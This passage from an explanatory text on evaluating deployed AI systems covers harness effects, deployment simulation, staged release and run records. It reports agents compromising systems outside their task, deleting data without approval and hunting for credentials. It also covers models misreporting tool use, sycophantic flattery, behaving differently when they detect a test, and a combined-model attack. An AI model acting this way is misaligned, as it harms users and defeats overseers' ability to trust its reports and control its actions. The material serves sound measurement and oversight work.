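*Safety Under Scaffolding* tested whether safety scores for bare models hold once the models are inside a harness. The study gave six models questions on bias, truthfulness, flattery and refusal, and scored 60,112 answers. When asked directly, the models gave a safe answer 75.9% of the time. One harness let the model work in a loop with simple tools, and another had a second copy of the model criticise its answer. Each lowered the average score by about 0.8 points, within the study's two-point margin for equivalence. A third harness, which split each question into smaller ones and combined the model's separate answers, lowered the score by 7.3 points.

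Much of that fall may come from how the harness changed the questions. Most were multiple choice, and the harness usually dropped the answer options when it split up a question. The study restored the options for 200 questions and five models. Four models recovered between 40% and 91% of their losses, while Llama 4 recovered nothing. Claude Opus 4.6 gave 189 safe answers when asked directly, 157 through the harness, and 186 through the harness with the options restored.

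In a separate experiment, rewriting multiple-choice questions as free-text ones changed the safety scores by about 5 to 20 points. The two versions were scored differently, so this change isn't purely due to behaviour either. The company's customers already type free-text requests, with no answer options to remove, so the 7.3-point fall doesn't predict how its assistant will perform.

The harness with the critic provides better evidence of a real change in behaviour, because it kept the answer options. On bias questions where the passage contained the answer, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9%. On questions where the right answer was that the passage didn't say, accuracy rose from 96.8% to 98.6%. In a follow-up experiment, stronger instructions to look for bias made the models more likely to answer "cannot be determined" even when the passage gave the answer. A safeguard that works well by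 itself can therefore make the whole system less accurate.

Averages also hid large differences between models. On the flattery questions, the splitting harness lowered Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. A company that measured the effect on one model could not assume it would be the same on another.

Adding document search can also make a model less safe. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An et al., 2025) found that models that answer safely on their own can answer unsafely when given retrieved documents, even harmless ones. Checking the model and the documents separately would not reveal this, so the company should send its 500 harmful requests through the assistant with document search switched on.

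### When the production harness is safer

The assembled system can also be safer than a test of the model suggests. After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI built an evaluation to measure how often a model compromises systems outside its task during cybersecurity exercises. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall to less than 1% of its original level when OpenAI replaced its lightweight research prompt with the production harness and system prompt of Codex, its coding product. OpenAI also reports a drop of more than 99% with ChatGPT's production harness and prompt.

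These results come from a single evaluation that OpenAI reported itself. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) warns against treating the figure as a general safety multiplier. A ratio also doesn't show how often the behaviour still happens. If the original rate were 20%, a hundredfold drop would leave 0.2%, or one run in 500. By the rule of three, it would take about 1,500 runs without a failure to show that the rate was no higher than that. The original rate still applies to models that OpenAI runs internally with the research set-up, where the July incident began.

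The harness also affects how capable a model appears. A different paper titled *Position*, by staff at the software company Tessl, lists Terminal-Bench success rates for Claude Opus 4.6 in nine harnesses, ranging from 58.0% to 79.8%. Gertler and colleagues cite a larger ratio for Claude Opus 4.5, which solved 2% of a set of mobile programming tasks in one harness and 12% in another. But the set had only 50 tasks, so the model solved one in the first harness and six in the second.

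### Stand-ins for missing parts

A component test often needs a stand-in, or mock, for a missing part. The mock is usually a simple program that returns prepared answers. The company might use one for its refund service so that tests don't pay out real money.

A stand-in contains its author's assumptions about the real part. If the author thinks the refund service accepts amounts in pounds, the stand-in will accept pounds too, and every test will pass. The mistake will appear only when the assistant calls the real service, which expects pence. A stand-in that always answers immediately would also hide the duplicate refunds that slow calls can cause.

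The company can reduce these risks by recording real replies, including errors and delays, and building the stand-in from them. It can also run the same checks on both the stand-in and a test copy of the real service, and repeat them when either changes.

Tests on recordings can't show how an agent would react to being blocked. OpenAI ran its automatic reviewer, a model that checks risky actions before an agent takes them, on records from the July incident. The reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record, which is good evidence that it can recognise such actions. But a live agent, once blocked, might have stopped or looked for another route.

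Stand-ins are hardest to check when another organisation controls the real part. Suppose the courier starts using its own AI agent to handle bookings. The company can imitate that agent in tests, but it may not know the agent's instructions or when they change. Reid and colleagues warn that interactions between agents from different organisations can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can address.

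### Which claims each test can support

A failed end-to-end test often doesn't show what to fix. *Position* points out that one run of an agent can take hours and still not show which part was at fault. Component tests can narrow the search. For example, Gertler and colleagues distinguish the sandbox, which limits what an agent's code can reach, from the permissions that determine which actions need approval. An agent can delete important files without leaving its sandbox, and approval rules can't contain code that has escaped. Separate tests would show which control had failed, which a single test of "security" could miss.

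Component tests also make rare conditions easy to reproduce. Suppose 1% of refund calls are slow and 0.1% of customers have two accounts with the same email address. If these are independent, both occur in about one refund request in 100,000, but a component test can create the combination every time it runs.

Component tests can disprove claims about the whole system. If the refund service fails on 5% of the requests it receives in production and no other part of the system can recover from those failures, the assistant can't complete more than 95% of refunds, however good its model is.

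Some narrow claims need little more than a component test. Suppose the refund service rejects any single payment above £100. If this limit is in the service's own code and there is no other way to pay out money, it holds whatever the model sends, even after the model or prompt changes. But the limit doesn't prevent two payments of £100, so a claim about the total a customer can receive needs more evidence.

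| Claim | Main evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| No single refund can exceed £100 | A component test of the refund service, and a check that no other route can pay out money |
| The filter catches 99% of a fixed list of harmful texts | A component test of the filter |
| Fewer than one in 1,000 harmful requests gets a harmful answer | End-to-end tests with search, memory and safeguards switched on |
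| 95% of refund requests end with the correct amount paid | End-to-end tests that check the payment records |
| 99% of replies arrive within ten seconds | End-to-end tests under production load |
| No customer sees another customer's data | End-to-end tests with several accounts, and a check of access controls in every store |

What users experience depends on all of a system's parts and the connections between them, so claims about it generally need end-to-end tests. These tests must be large enough to detect the claimed effect. Richard and colleagues cite a review of ten recent methods for coordinating agents. For seven of them, the reported effect was smaller than the normal variation between runs.

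## Measuring the gap by simulated deployment and staged release

A company can also measure the gap between test and production directly, by trying a new system on real traffic before release and then checking its forecasts against what users receive. For example, a company that wants to move its assistant to a new model revision can take the months of customer conversations it already has with the current assistant, have the new model write the next reply in each one, and count the failures. OpenAI calls this deployment simulation, and *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* tests it on the GPT-5 series.

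### From old conversations to a forecast

OpenAI's procedure has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to the chosen message and delete the rest.
2. Give these openings to the candidate model, in an environment as close to production as possible, and save its next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
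4. Fix the grading instructions for each kind of misbehaviour and count the replies that show it. That share is the forecast for production.
5. After release, grade a sample of the new model's real conversations with the same instructions and compare the two rates.

The openings are a random sample of real traffic, so the company doesn't need to reweight the results by request type unless its customers start asking for different things.

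The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, of which about 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They tracked 20 behaviours, from hateful content to false claims about using tools, with GPT-5 Thinking as the grader. They left out business accounts, the API, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI train on their data, so the forecasts cover only part of the traffic. The method also simulates only one reply, though in preliminary experiments simulating more turns didn't meaningfully improve the results.

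OpenAI registered its forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before the team looked at the outcomes, so the team couldn't fit the new forecasts to the results. But only the March forecasts could have informed the decision to release GPT-5.4, and they were not significantly better than forecasts from OpenAI's existing tests (p = 0.13).

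### How good the forecasts were

A release decision may depend on whether a misbehaviour will become more or less common. The researchers compared the simulation's predictions with those from OpenAI's difficult-prompt tests, which reuse conversations that made earlier models misbehave. The comparison covered nine kinds of disallowed content across three model changes, giving 27 cases. The production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of them. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of those 13 cases (92%), compared with seven (54%) for the difficult prompts.

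The difficult prompts gave six wrong predictions, three of them on extremist content. None of the models failed the prompts on extremism, so the test predicted no change each time. Excluding extremist content, the simulation was right in nine cases out of ten and the difficult prompts were right in seven. Ten cases are too few to show how much better the simulation is.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale between predicted and realised rates, across all 20 behaviours and three releases. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. The correlation is high partly because some behaviours are far more common than others in every model. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation's forecasts and 0.87 for assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would continue.

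In the formal comparison, the simulation did not beat the simple assumption that rates would stay the same overall (p = 0.66). It gave the better forecast for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. Splitting the results this way makes the simulation look more useful than it is, because a forecast of no change is bound to do badly on behaviours that changed, and nobody knows in advance which those will be.

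The following rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in production | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lies about tools would triple, an increase that could not have been predicted from the previous rate. Its worst error was on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator and behaves as if it had searched the web. It predicted one such reply in about 59,000, but the real rate was one in about 2,800, 21 times as high.

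Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. When the researchers later simulated that release, their automated search found the behaviour, so running the simulation beforehand would have revealed it before GPT-5.1 reached users. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common behaviour.

### Separating the sources of error

A forecast can be wrong because the old openings differ from what users send the new model, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the production environment. The researchers separated these two errors by also running GPT-5.4 on openings from its own real conversations. Its failure rate is r(5.4→5.2) on openings from GPT-5.2's conversations, r(5.4→5.4) on openings from its own, and r(5.4) in production.

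| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| r(5.4→5.4) with r(5.4) | The effect of the simulated environment |
| r(5.4→5.2) with r(5.4→5.4) | The effect of using older openings |
| r(5.4→5.2) with r(5.4) | The full error of the forecast |

As ratios, the first two multiply to give the third:

r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)].

The two errors can therefore cancel. If the environment halved the rate of some behaviour and the older openings doubled it, the forecast would be exactly right by luck.

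The largest errors came mostly from the simulated environment. If it had matched production perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The older openings can therefore explain at most that much of the calculator-hacking error, which leaves a factor of at least eight for the environment. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the simulation used different software from production to generate replies, and they have since fixed this.

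The company can check its simulation before it has a new model. It can simulate the assistant that customers already use, starting from the openings of that assistant's real conversations, and compare the simulated failure rate with the real failure rate. The model and the openings are the same, so any difference beyond chance comes from the environment.

Traffic changes over time, so using older conversation openings was also a problem, though a smaller one. For the typical behaviour, the rate varied more during one model's deployment than between successive models, perhaps partly because of changes to the system prompt. A company that compares the week before a release with the week after could easily mistake this drift for an effect of the new model. The researchers now think they should have used only the most recent conversations.

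### Simulated tools and public conversations

Agents are harder to simulate because the candidate model may call a tool that issues a refund or deletes a file. If the tools were live, the simulation could cause the harm it is meant to predict. OpenAI instead has a second language model simulate the results of tool calls.

To test this, the researchers used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff. They gave the tool simulator the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only access to network services. A judging model then saw a real and a simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these resources and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them. Random guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. The researchers had tuned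 both the simulator and the judge over eight rounds, so the method may work less well on new kinds of sessions.

OpenAI used the method before releasing GPT-6 Astra. Across 54,218 internal coding tasks, its monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without approval, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. That difference is too large to be due to chance. However, Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials, which the totals alone don't show. The judge picked Astra's simulated runs as real 42.6% of the time, so the simulation was still fairly convincing. OpenAI treats the result as evidence about use by its own staff, whose tasks differ from those of its customers.

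Outside testers don't have a developer's private logs, so the researchers repeated the simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, up from 1.75 with the private logs. When two models were compared, the WildChat forecasts were right about which would misbehave less in 63.9% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. In a companion article, OpenAI reports that the forecasts were worst for technical and agentic misbehaviour, where use has changed most since the chats took place. WildChat users were talking to ChatGPT, so the method may also work less well for other companies' models.

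### Evaluation awareness

A model that can tell it is in a test may behave differently, and the effect on a measured failure rate can be large. Suppose the assistant gives a harmful answer to 1% of harmful requests that it takes to be real and 0.1% of those that it takes to be tests. If it suspects a test in 75% of test runs and never in production, the measured rate is

0.75 × 0.1% + 0.25 × 1% ≈ 0.33%,

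a third of the rate its customers would see. The bias can also run the other way. OpenAI notes that a model may act carelessly because it wrongly believes it is in a toy environment.

The deployment-simulation researchers measured awareness in GPT-5.2's replies in three ways. A separate copy of the model read each whole conversation and judged whether it came from a test. A monitor searched the reasoning for statements that the model was being tested for alignment, meaning whether its behaviour matches its developer's intentions. Another monitor looked for "metagaming", or any reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee the model. OpenAI uses this broader category because models often don't distinguish a test from training.

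| Source of the conversations | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about grading or oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional tests | 98.9–100% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.84–76.0% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.1% | Within 2.6 times the production rate | Within 2.6 times the production rate |
| Production | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |

The first column shows that the model can recognise tests when asked, but not that it considers whether it is being tested while it works. It mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

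Simulation may hide the test less well from newer models. In the coding simulation for Astra, the model's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. A mix of other models produced those sessions, so Astra's reasoning may mention tests more often even in real use. When OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model had shown awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This result is reassuring only if the models' awareness of a test shows up in their reasoning.

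*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to tell test prompts from ordinary ones. The probes did better than chance for all six models and checkpoints, although a model may rarely mention the difference in its reasoning. But the test prompts came from three benchmarks and the ordinary ones from WildChat, so a probe may have detected the style of benchmark questions rather than a belief about being tested.

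*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) studied a model trained to behave this way. The model produced a telltale marker more often when its system prompt called the task an evaluation, and almost never when the prompt said it was not one. Telling the model it was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because developers can also evaluate a deployed model. The experiment shows that one line in a prompt can switch such behaviour on or off, but it does not show how many ordinary models behave this way.

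### Replay, shadow running and canary release

After simulation, a company can introduce a system to real users gradually. In *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026) set out an evaluation ladder for agents that keep online services running. It starts with fixed datasets and moves up through replay of past events, a sandbox, shadow running and a canary release. They say a claim should never go beyond the highest rung that testers have reached. Of the 22 systems they reviewed, only two could change a live service, and neither had evidence from a controlled comparison in production.

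In replay, the new system processes recorded requests, as in deployment simulation. In shadow running, it processes live requests alongside the old system, but customers see only the old system's replies. In a canary release, a small share of customers use the new system. Continuous production tests carry on after the full release.

| Method | What it can establish | What it can miss | Main risk |
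|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | How the new system answers past requests | New kinds of request, and customers' reactions | Testers see private conversations |
| Shadow running | How it answers today's requests on production servers | Customers' reactions, and the results of actions | Extra load, or a real action that nobody blocked |
| Canary release | Whole conversations, completed actions and complaints | Rare failures, and problems that appear only at full load | Some customers experience the failures |
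| Continuous production tests | Changes after release | Anything that the prompts or graders don't cover | All customers may be affected before the company notices |

Shadow running is particularly difficult with agents. If the company's shadow assistant could call the refund service, customers would get two refunds. The company has to block the call and invent a result, so everything the shadow assistant does afterwards depends on that invented result. Conversations have a similar problem, because each customer's next message responds to the old assistant's reply rather than the shadow assistant's.

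A canary release avoids both problems, but its servers may be nearly idle. If the new system serves 1% of customers with 10% of the servers, the company learns little about large batches, timeouts or rate limits. The company can make the load more realistic by giving the canary only 1% of the servers.

The methods also differ in how quickly they can reveal a rare failure. By the rule of three, a failure that occurs on one request in 100,000 has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in about 300,000 requests. If the company handles 100,000 requests a day, a shadow copy running on all of them reaches that number in three days. A canary with 1% of the traffic takes 300 days, and about three customers would experience the failure in that time. A daily run of 500 test prompts would take 600 days, even if those prompts triggered the failure as often as real requests do.

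Measuring a change in how often such a failure occurs takes far more requests. To have an 80% chance of detecting that the failure rate has doubled, the company needs about 23.5/p requests for each version, where p is the original rate. Here that is 2.35 million requests per version, which is more than a 1% canary could collect in a useful time at this company's volume.

A failure may also occur without anyone recognising it. When the deployment-simulation researchers looked for new types of misbehaviour, they assumed that they would notice a type once it had occurred ten times. To keep the chance of missing any of up to ten new types to at most 5%, each would have to occur 20 times on average, which in 700,000 conversations means about one in 35,000. For behaviours that it already tracks, OpenAI puts the limit of its method at about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in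 ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

Finding rare but severe failures therefore still requires tests that deliberately provoke them. Zhao and colleagues likewise say that the higher rungs of their ladder don't replace the lower ones.

### The GPT-4o sycophancy release

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed the company's checks.

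The offline tests generally looked good, but none of the tests that OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a small A/B test, which gave some users the update while others kept the old version, those who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI decided to release the update because its scores were good.

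A larger trial would probably have made the mistake worse. More users reduce the effect of chance, but this trial measured whether people liked the replies, and people often like agreeable ones. The update had also added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks helped weaken the signal that had limited sycophancy. Because the training rewarded approval and the trial measured it, the trial was poorly suited to catching the fault. Each change in the update had also looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

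OpenAI monitored the release for two days. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and that night the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a few days' exposure affected many people.

OpenAI has since promised to block releases over concerns about behaviour even when A/B tests look good, to add sycophancy tests to its release process, and in some cases to let volunteers try a model first. Deployment simulation might have caught the fault, but only with a grader designed to detect it, and even then it could have underestimated how often the fault would occur. A year later, the simulation for GPT-5.4 tracked whether the model encouraged emotional reliance, and it predicted only a third of the real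 rate.

### Tests that continue after release

After a full release, the company can keep sending fixed prompts through the live service, as Anthropic decided to do after its faults in 2025. It can also grade a random sample of real conversations, as in the last step of deployment simulation. Fixed prompts show whether the system has changed, because the requests stay the same. Real conversations also reveal new uses. When OpenAI reviewed the sycophancy release, it realised how many people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. This had been less common a year earlier, so a set of prompts fixed then would have contained few such requests.

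Continuous tests are useful only if the company can act on them. Zhao and colleagues would have operators withdraw an agent's authority if it starts taking more actions that the evidence doesn't support, or if the monitoring data changes. The agent would then return to shadow running until new replay and canary results justified letting it act again. The company would need to keep the old version of its assistant ready to serve customers while the new one runs unseen.

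## What to record and when to test again

When a weekly check shows that the assistant is failing more often, the company has to find out what changed since the original test. It can do that only if someone wrote down what the test used. A run record is the stored description of everything that could have affected a test result.

### The fields of a run record

| Field | What to store | Reason |
|---|---|---|
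| Model | Hashes of the weights and the tokenizer (the software that cuts text into tokens) | One product name can cover several revisions |
| Precision | Number formats and any quantisation method | Some 4-bit copies refuse far less often than the original |
| Accelerator | Type and number of chips | They affect the order of addition, which can change an answer |
| Software | Exact versions of the serving program, drivers and libraries | Two serving programs can treat the same tool call differently |
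| Batch and load | Batch sizes, requests per second, state of the prefix cache | Other users' traffic can change a reply |
| Latency | The full spread of response times, every time limit, automatic retries | Rare slow calls cause duplicate actions, and an average hides them |
| Harness | Code version, system prompt, tool descriptions, memory at the start | One added line in a prompt can lower quality |
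| Browser | Version, window size, extensions, login state | These decide which page the agent sees |
| Network path | Proxies, name servers, outgoing address, log of traffic | A site may accept an office address and block a data centre |
| Knowledge corpus | Copies of the documents and the index, embedding model, number of chunks fetched | An old index can supply a withdrawn policy |
| Safeguards | Filters, their thresholds, and what happens when they time out | Some services send the reply unchecked |
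| Sampling | Temperature, seed, output limit, share of replies that reach the limit | A short limit cuts off correct answers |
| Scoring | Scorer version, raw replies, tool calls | The company can correct a faulty scorer without new runs |

The last two rows can matter more than the choice of model. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran Qwen3-8B on the GSM8K school maths problems. The model scored 0.08% when it could write only eight tokens per answer and 93.18% when it could write 1,024. Verma also scored a single set of answers with three rules for finding the final number in the text, and accuracy ranged from 54.59% to 90.37%. The book doesn't include the run records behind these figures, so readers can't audit them the way Verma recommends.

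Researchers often don't report which serving software they used. Verma cites a survey by Pape and colleagues, who found 9,018 papers that ran language models locally. Among those that released no code, only about 36% named the serving software. Changing only that software moved one reasoning model's GSM8K score by up to 16.6 points and the success rate of jailbreaks by 8.9 points.

Raw records can make it possible to correct a result after a test. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, tested agents on τ-bench, where the scorer compares the database an agent leaves behind with the correct one. To produce the correct one, the scorer reset the database and ran the reference solution, but it never restored the agent's version. Chen's own harness then scored each run again, so it treated the reference solution's database as the agent's. Because Chen had kept every tool call,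 software could replay the calls on a clean database. The success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%, and a different agent ranked first. The benchmark's own runner did not have the problem because it scores each run only once.

Verma recommends creating the record before the run starts, because a record reconstructed later can miss the setting that changed the result. Software should reject a run if a required field is empty or if the model's name is a label that can later refer to different weights. Before accepting a score, testers check how many replies hit the output limit and read a sample of the correct, incorrect and unreadable answers. Before comparing two scores, they list every condition that differed and count how many answers changed from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong.

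A complete record makes a result auditable but doesn't make the system deterministic. The record may show that the server used continuous batching but not which requests shared each batch, and a fixed seed doesn't control rounding. To replay a run exactly, the company would also need the timing and order of all requests, the cache contents, the random states and a copy of the whole software environment. Verma calls this a replay bundle. A claim about a failure rate rarely needs one, because it concerns how often the assistant fails, not the wording of each reply.

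It also helps to record what kind of evidence each test provides. Zhao and colleagues grade evidence from E0, an untested idea, to E4, a controlled comparison in production. A benchmark (E1) shows which system is more accurate, and a replay of past incidents (E2) adds realistic cases but is done with hindsight. A deployment or user study (E3) shows that people use the system, though not that it helps them. Each grade applies only to the part of the system that testers evaluated. If the assistant's search software runs in production but the model has only answered benchmark questions, the evidence about the model is still E1.

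### A worked record for the support assistant

Suppose the company runs an open-weight model on its own servers. The assistant has a browser for booking couriers and a help-centre corpus for answering policy questions. The company wants to make three claims:

- Fewer than 1% of harmful requests get a harmful answer.
- At least 95% of policy questions get the right answer.
- At least 90% of courier bookings succeed.

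In the test environment, the assistant gave no harmful answers to 3,000 harmful requests. It answered 485 of 500 policy questions correctly (97%) and completed 190 of 200 bookings (95%). These results support all three claims for the test environment. The company then compares that environment with production.

| Field | Test value | Production value | How the company checked the difference | Claim affected |
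|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and tokenizer | Hash ending 7f3c | Hash ending 7f3c | Compared hashes on every server | All three |
| Precision | BF16 | 8-bit | Sent 1,000 harmful requests through both at the busiest hour: no label flips | Harmful answers |
| Batch size | 1 | Up to 32 | Used the same 1,000 pairs | Harmful answers |
| Safeguards | Filter off | Filter on, but late for 2% of replies | Delayed the filter on purpose: replies went out unchecked | Harmful answers |
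| Index | Current documents only | Also contains 150 withdrawn documents | Ran the 500 questions on production servers with each index: 97% and 91% correct | Policy answers |
| Browser | Wide window | Narrow window | Made 200 live bookings with production settings: 16 failed in the mobile menu | Courier bookings |
| Network path | Office address | Cloud proxy | Used the same 200 bookings: the courier's site blocked 20 | Courier bookings |
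| Slowest 1% of tool calls | 0.3 seconds | 4 seconds | Delayed calls by four seconds: idempotency keys prevented duplicates | Courier bookings |

The claim about harmful answers still holds. The clean tests limit the failure rate to about 0.1%, and the clean pairs add at most about 0.3 percentage points, so the total is well below 1%. Those tests ran with the filter off, so a late filter can't raise the failure rate in production above the figure from the tests.

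The other two claims fail. In production, the assistant answers 91% of policy questions correctly and completes 82% of bookings (164 of 200), and chance alone can't plausibly explain either shortfall. The company can publish lower figures, or it can remove the withdrawn documents, widen the browser window and ask the courier to allow the proxy's address. Each repair changes the system, so the company then has to repeat the affected test.

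### Retest rules

How much the company must retest depends on both the change and the claim.

| Change | Harmful answers | Policy answers | Courier bookings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit to 4-bit precision | Paired check | Paired check | End-to-end rerun |
| Load doubles | Paired check | Paired check | End-to-end rerun |
| New index | Paired check | End-to-end rerun | Claim stands |
| Courier redesigns its site | Claim stands | Claim stands | End-to-end rerun |
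| New scoring rule | Rescore stored replies | Rescore stored replies | Rescore stored runs |
| New tool or second agent | Claim invalid | End-to-end rerun | End-to-end rerun |
| New model revision | Claim invalid | Claim invalid | Claim invalid |

In a paired check, the company sends the same requests through the old and new configurations. If the result stays within the margin it chose in advance, the claim still holds. If not, the company needs to rerun the full test. Bookings need a full rerun more often because small differences can build up over their many steps. A new index needs a paired check for harmful answers because retrieved documents can affect refusals.

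The company should compare each new configuration with the one it originally tested. If it compares each configuration only with the previous one, and each check allows the failure rate to rise by 0.3 points, the rate could rise by 3 points over ten changes even though every check passed.

When a claim becomes invalid, the company has to withdraw it until new tests support it. The company has to search for new kinds of failure as well as repeat the old tests, because a new revision may fail on requests that nobody thought to include. Claims that rest on ordinary code, such as the £100 limit on a single refund, can remain valid.

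Adding a second agent also invalidates the claim about harmful answers. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker who combined two models got unsafe output 43% of the time, although each model complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone. This result shows why testing the two agents separately can't restore the claim. The 43% figure doesn't predict what a helpful second agent would do, because the combination in the experiment was deliberately hostile.

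After a failure in production, the team has to decide whether its claim about the system still stands. If the claim is that customers can't see each other's data, a single case disproves it. If the claim is that fewer than 1% of answers are harmful, one harmful answer is compatible with it. The team should investigate that answer and perhaps run a new test, but the claim can stand in the meantime.

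Retesting after every small edit would be impractical. Richard and colleagues suggest plans that approve a limited range of changes in advance. The company might let its help-centre staff add up to 20 documents a week without further approval, as long as the assistant still passes a fixed test of 100 policy questions.

### Expiry dates and owners

Retest rules work only for changes that someone notices. The courier may redesign its site without warning, customers may start asking different questions, and the assistant's stored memories may slowly change its behaviour. Where testers can't produce the evidence, Richard and colleagues propose managing the remaining uncertainty with defined expiry conditions and named owners.

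An expiry date limits how long an unnoticed change can undermine a claim. The formula for the chance that another session changes a shared record also applies here. With one unnoticed change a year on average, evidence that is six months old has a 39% chance of being out of date. To keep that chance below 10%, the company would have to repeat the test about every five and a half weeks. The booking test depends on a website that the company doesn't control, so its results should expire much sooner than those of the refund limit test.

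To check whether memory has changed an assistant's behavior, Richard and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of the system as testers approved it, including its starting memory, and regularly giving it a sample of live requests. If the copy and the production assistant used to give similar answers but no longer do, and both still have the same model and settings, the production assistant's accumulated memory is a likely cause.

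Each claim needs a named owner who knows when its evidence expires and has the authority to withdraw the claim. The owner should not be the manager whose product launch depends on it. A search team that changes the index, or an operations team that changes the servers, may not realise that the change affects a promise to customers. The company can set its release software to compare every change with the run record and alert the claim's owner when a field differs.

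### What standards and laws require

Under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, developers should preferably run tests on the target computer, the kind that will fly. They may run some tests on simulators, but they must run selected tests on the target computer with its software and hardware together, because some errors appear only there. Regulators accept the standard as one way to show compliance, and a manufacturer that wants to use another method has to persuade them that it is adequate. Testing on the target computer is harder with a hosted AI model, which may run on several types of chip shared by a changing set of users.

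Under the Measure function of the *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, developers should demonstrate performance under conditions similar to deployment and document how far the results generalise. The framework is voluntary and does not specify how similar the conditions must be. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU, gives outside evaluators similar advice in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Test conditions should reflect real use as far as is practical, and evaluators who adjust a test between runs should record each change, the reason for it and its effect. This guidance is also voluntary, and it does not cover agents or tests of safeguards.

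Article 9 of the EU's AI Act, which is binding, requires developers to test high-risk systems before release and to ensure that they perform consistently for their intended purpose. Developers may test in real-world conditions but don't have to. These duties have not yet taken effect, and an ordinary refund assistant probably wouldn't count as high-risk. Article 2 excludes testing before release from the Act unless the test takes place in real-world conditions, so the most realistic kind of pre-release test can bring legal duties that a laboratory test avoids. The exclusion doesn't remove the duty to test a high-risk system before selling it.

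Developers of the most advanced models face more detailed rules if they sign the EU's general-purpose AI code of practice. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires them to test a model with tools and a harness equivalent to those it is expected to be used with. They can show that results hold outside the test by documenting how the test environment differs from the real one. Their testing must also match the skill of likely attackers, so a model may need some tests under ordinary conditions and others under much harsher ones.

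Signatories to the code send the EU's AI Office a report that lists the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate their safety case. They must update the report if one of those conditions occurs, if new tools or more computing power materially change what the model can do, or if its use changes materially. A developer that deliberately changes a released model must finish the new assessment before the changed model goes on sale. The most capable models also need an updated report at least every six months, unless, for example, their abilities and behaviour have not changed. The code requires clear owners for each risk, and a senior manager who monitors risk must not also run the product business that may create it.

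Signing the code is voluntary, but the legal obligations behind it apply whether or not a developer signs. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regulators will assume that a developer who follows the code complies with the Act, which gives companies a reason to sign. The chairs who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 developers would fall under these rules. The company with the support assistant would not be one of them, though it could use the same triggers in its own retest rules.

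### Cost, trade secrets and closed services

A full record takes up little storage. At 5 kilobytes each, 3,000 text replies take up 15 megabytes. Recordings of 200 bookings, with 40 one-megabyte screenshots each, take up 8 gigabytes. Verma points out that recording a setting has a negligible effect on speed, whereas forcing the server to use fixed batches or deterministic software can slow it considerably. The larger expense is staff time to check the differences, which the company can limit by checking only those that could affect one of its claims. The International Network tells evaluators to weigh thoroughness against cost, but leaves open whether less computationally demanding versions of a test count as good practice.

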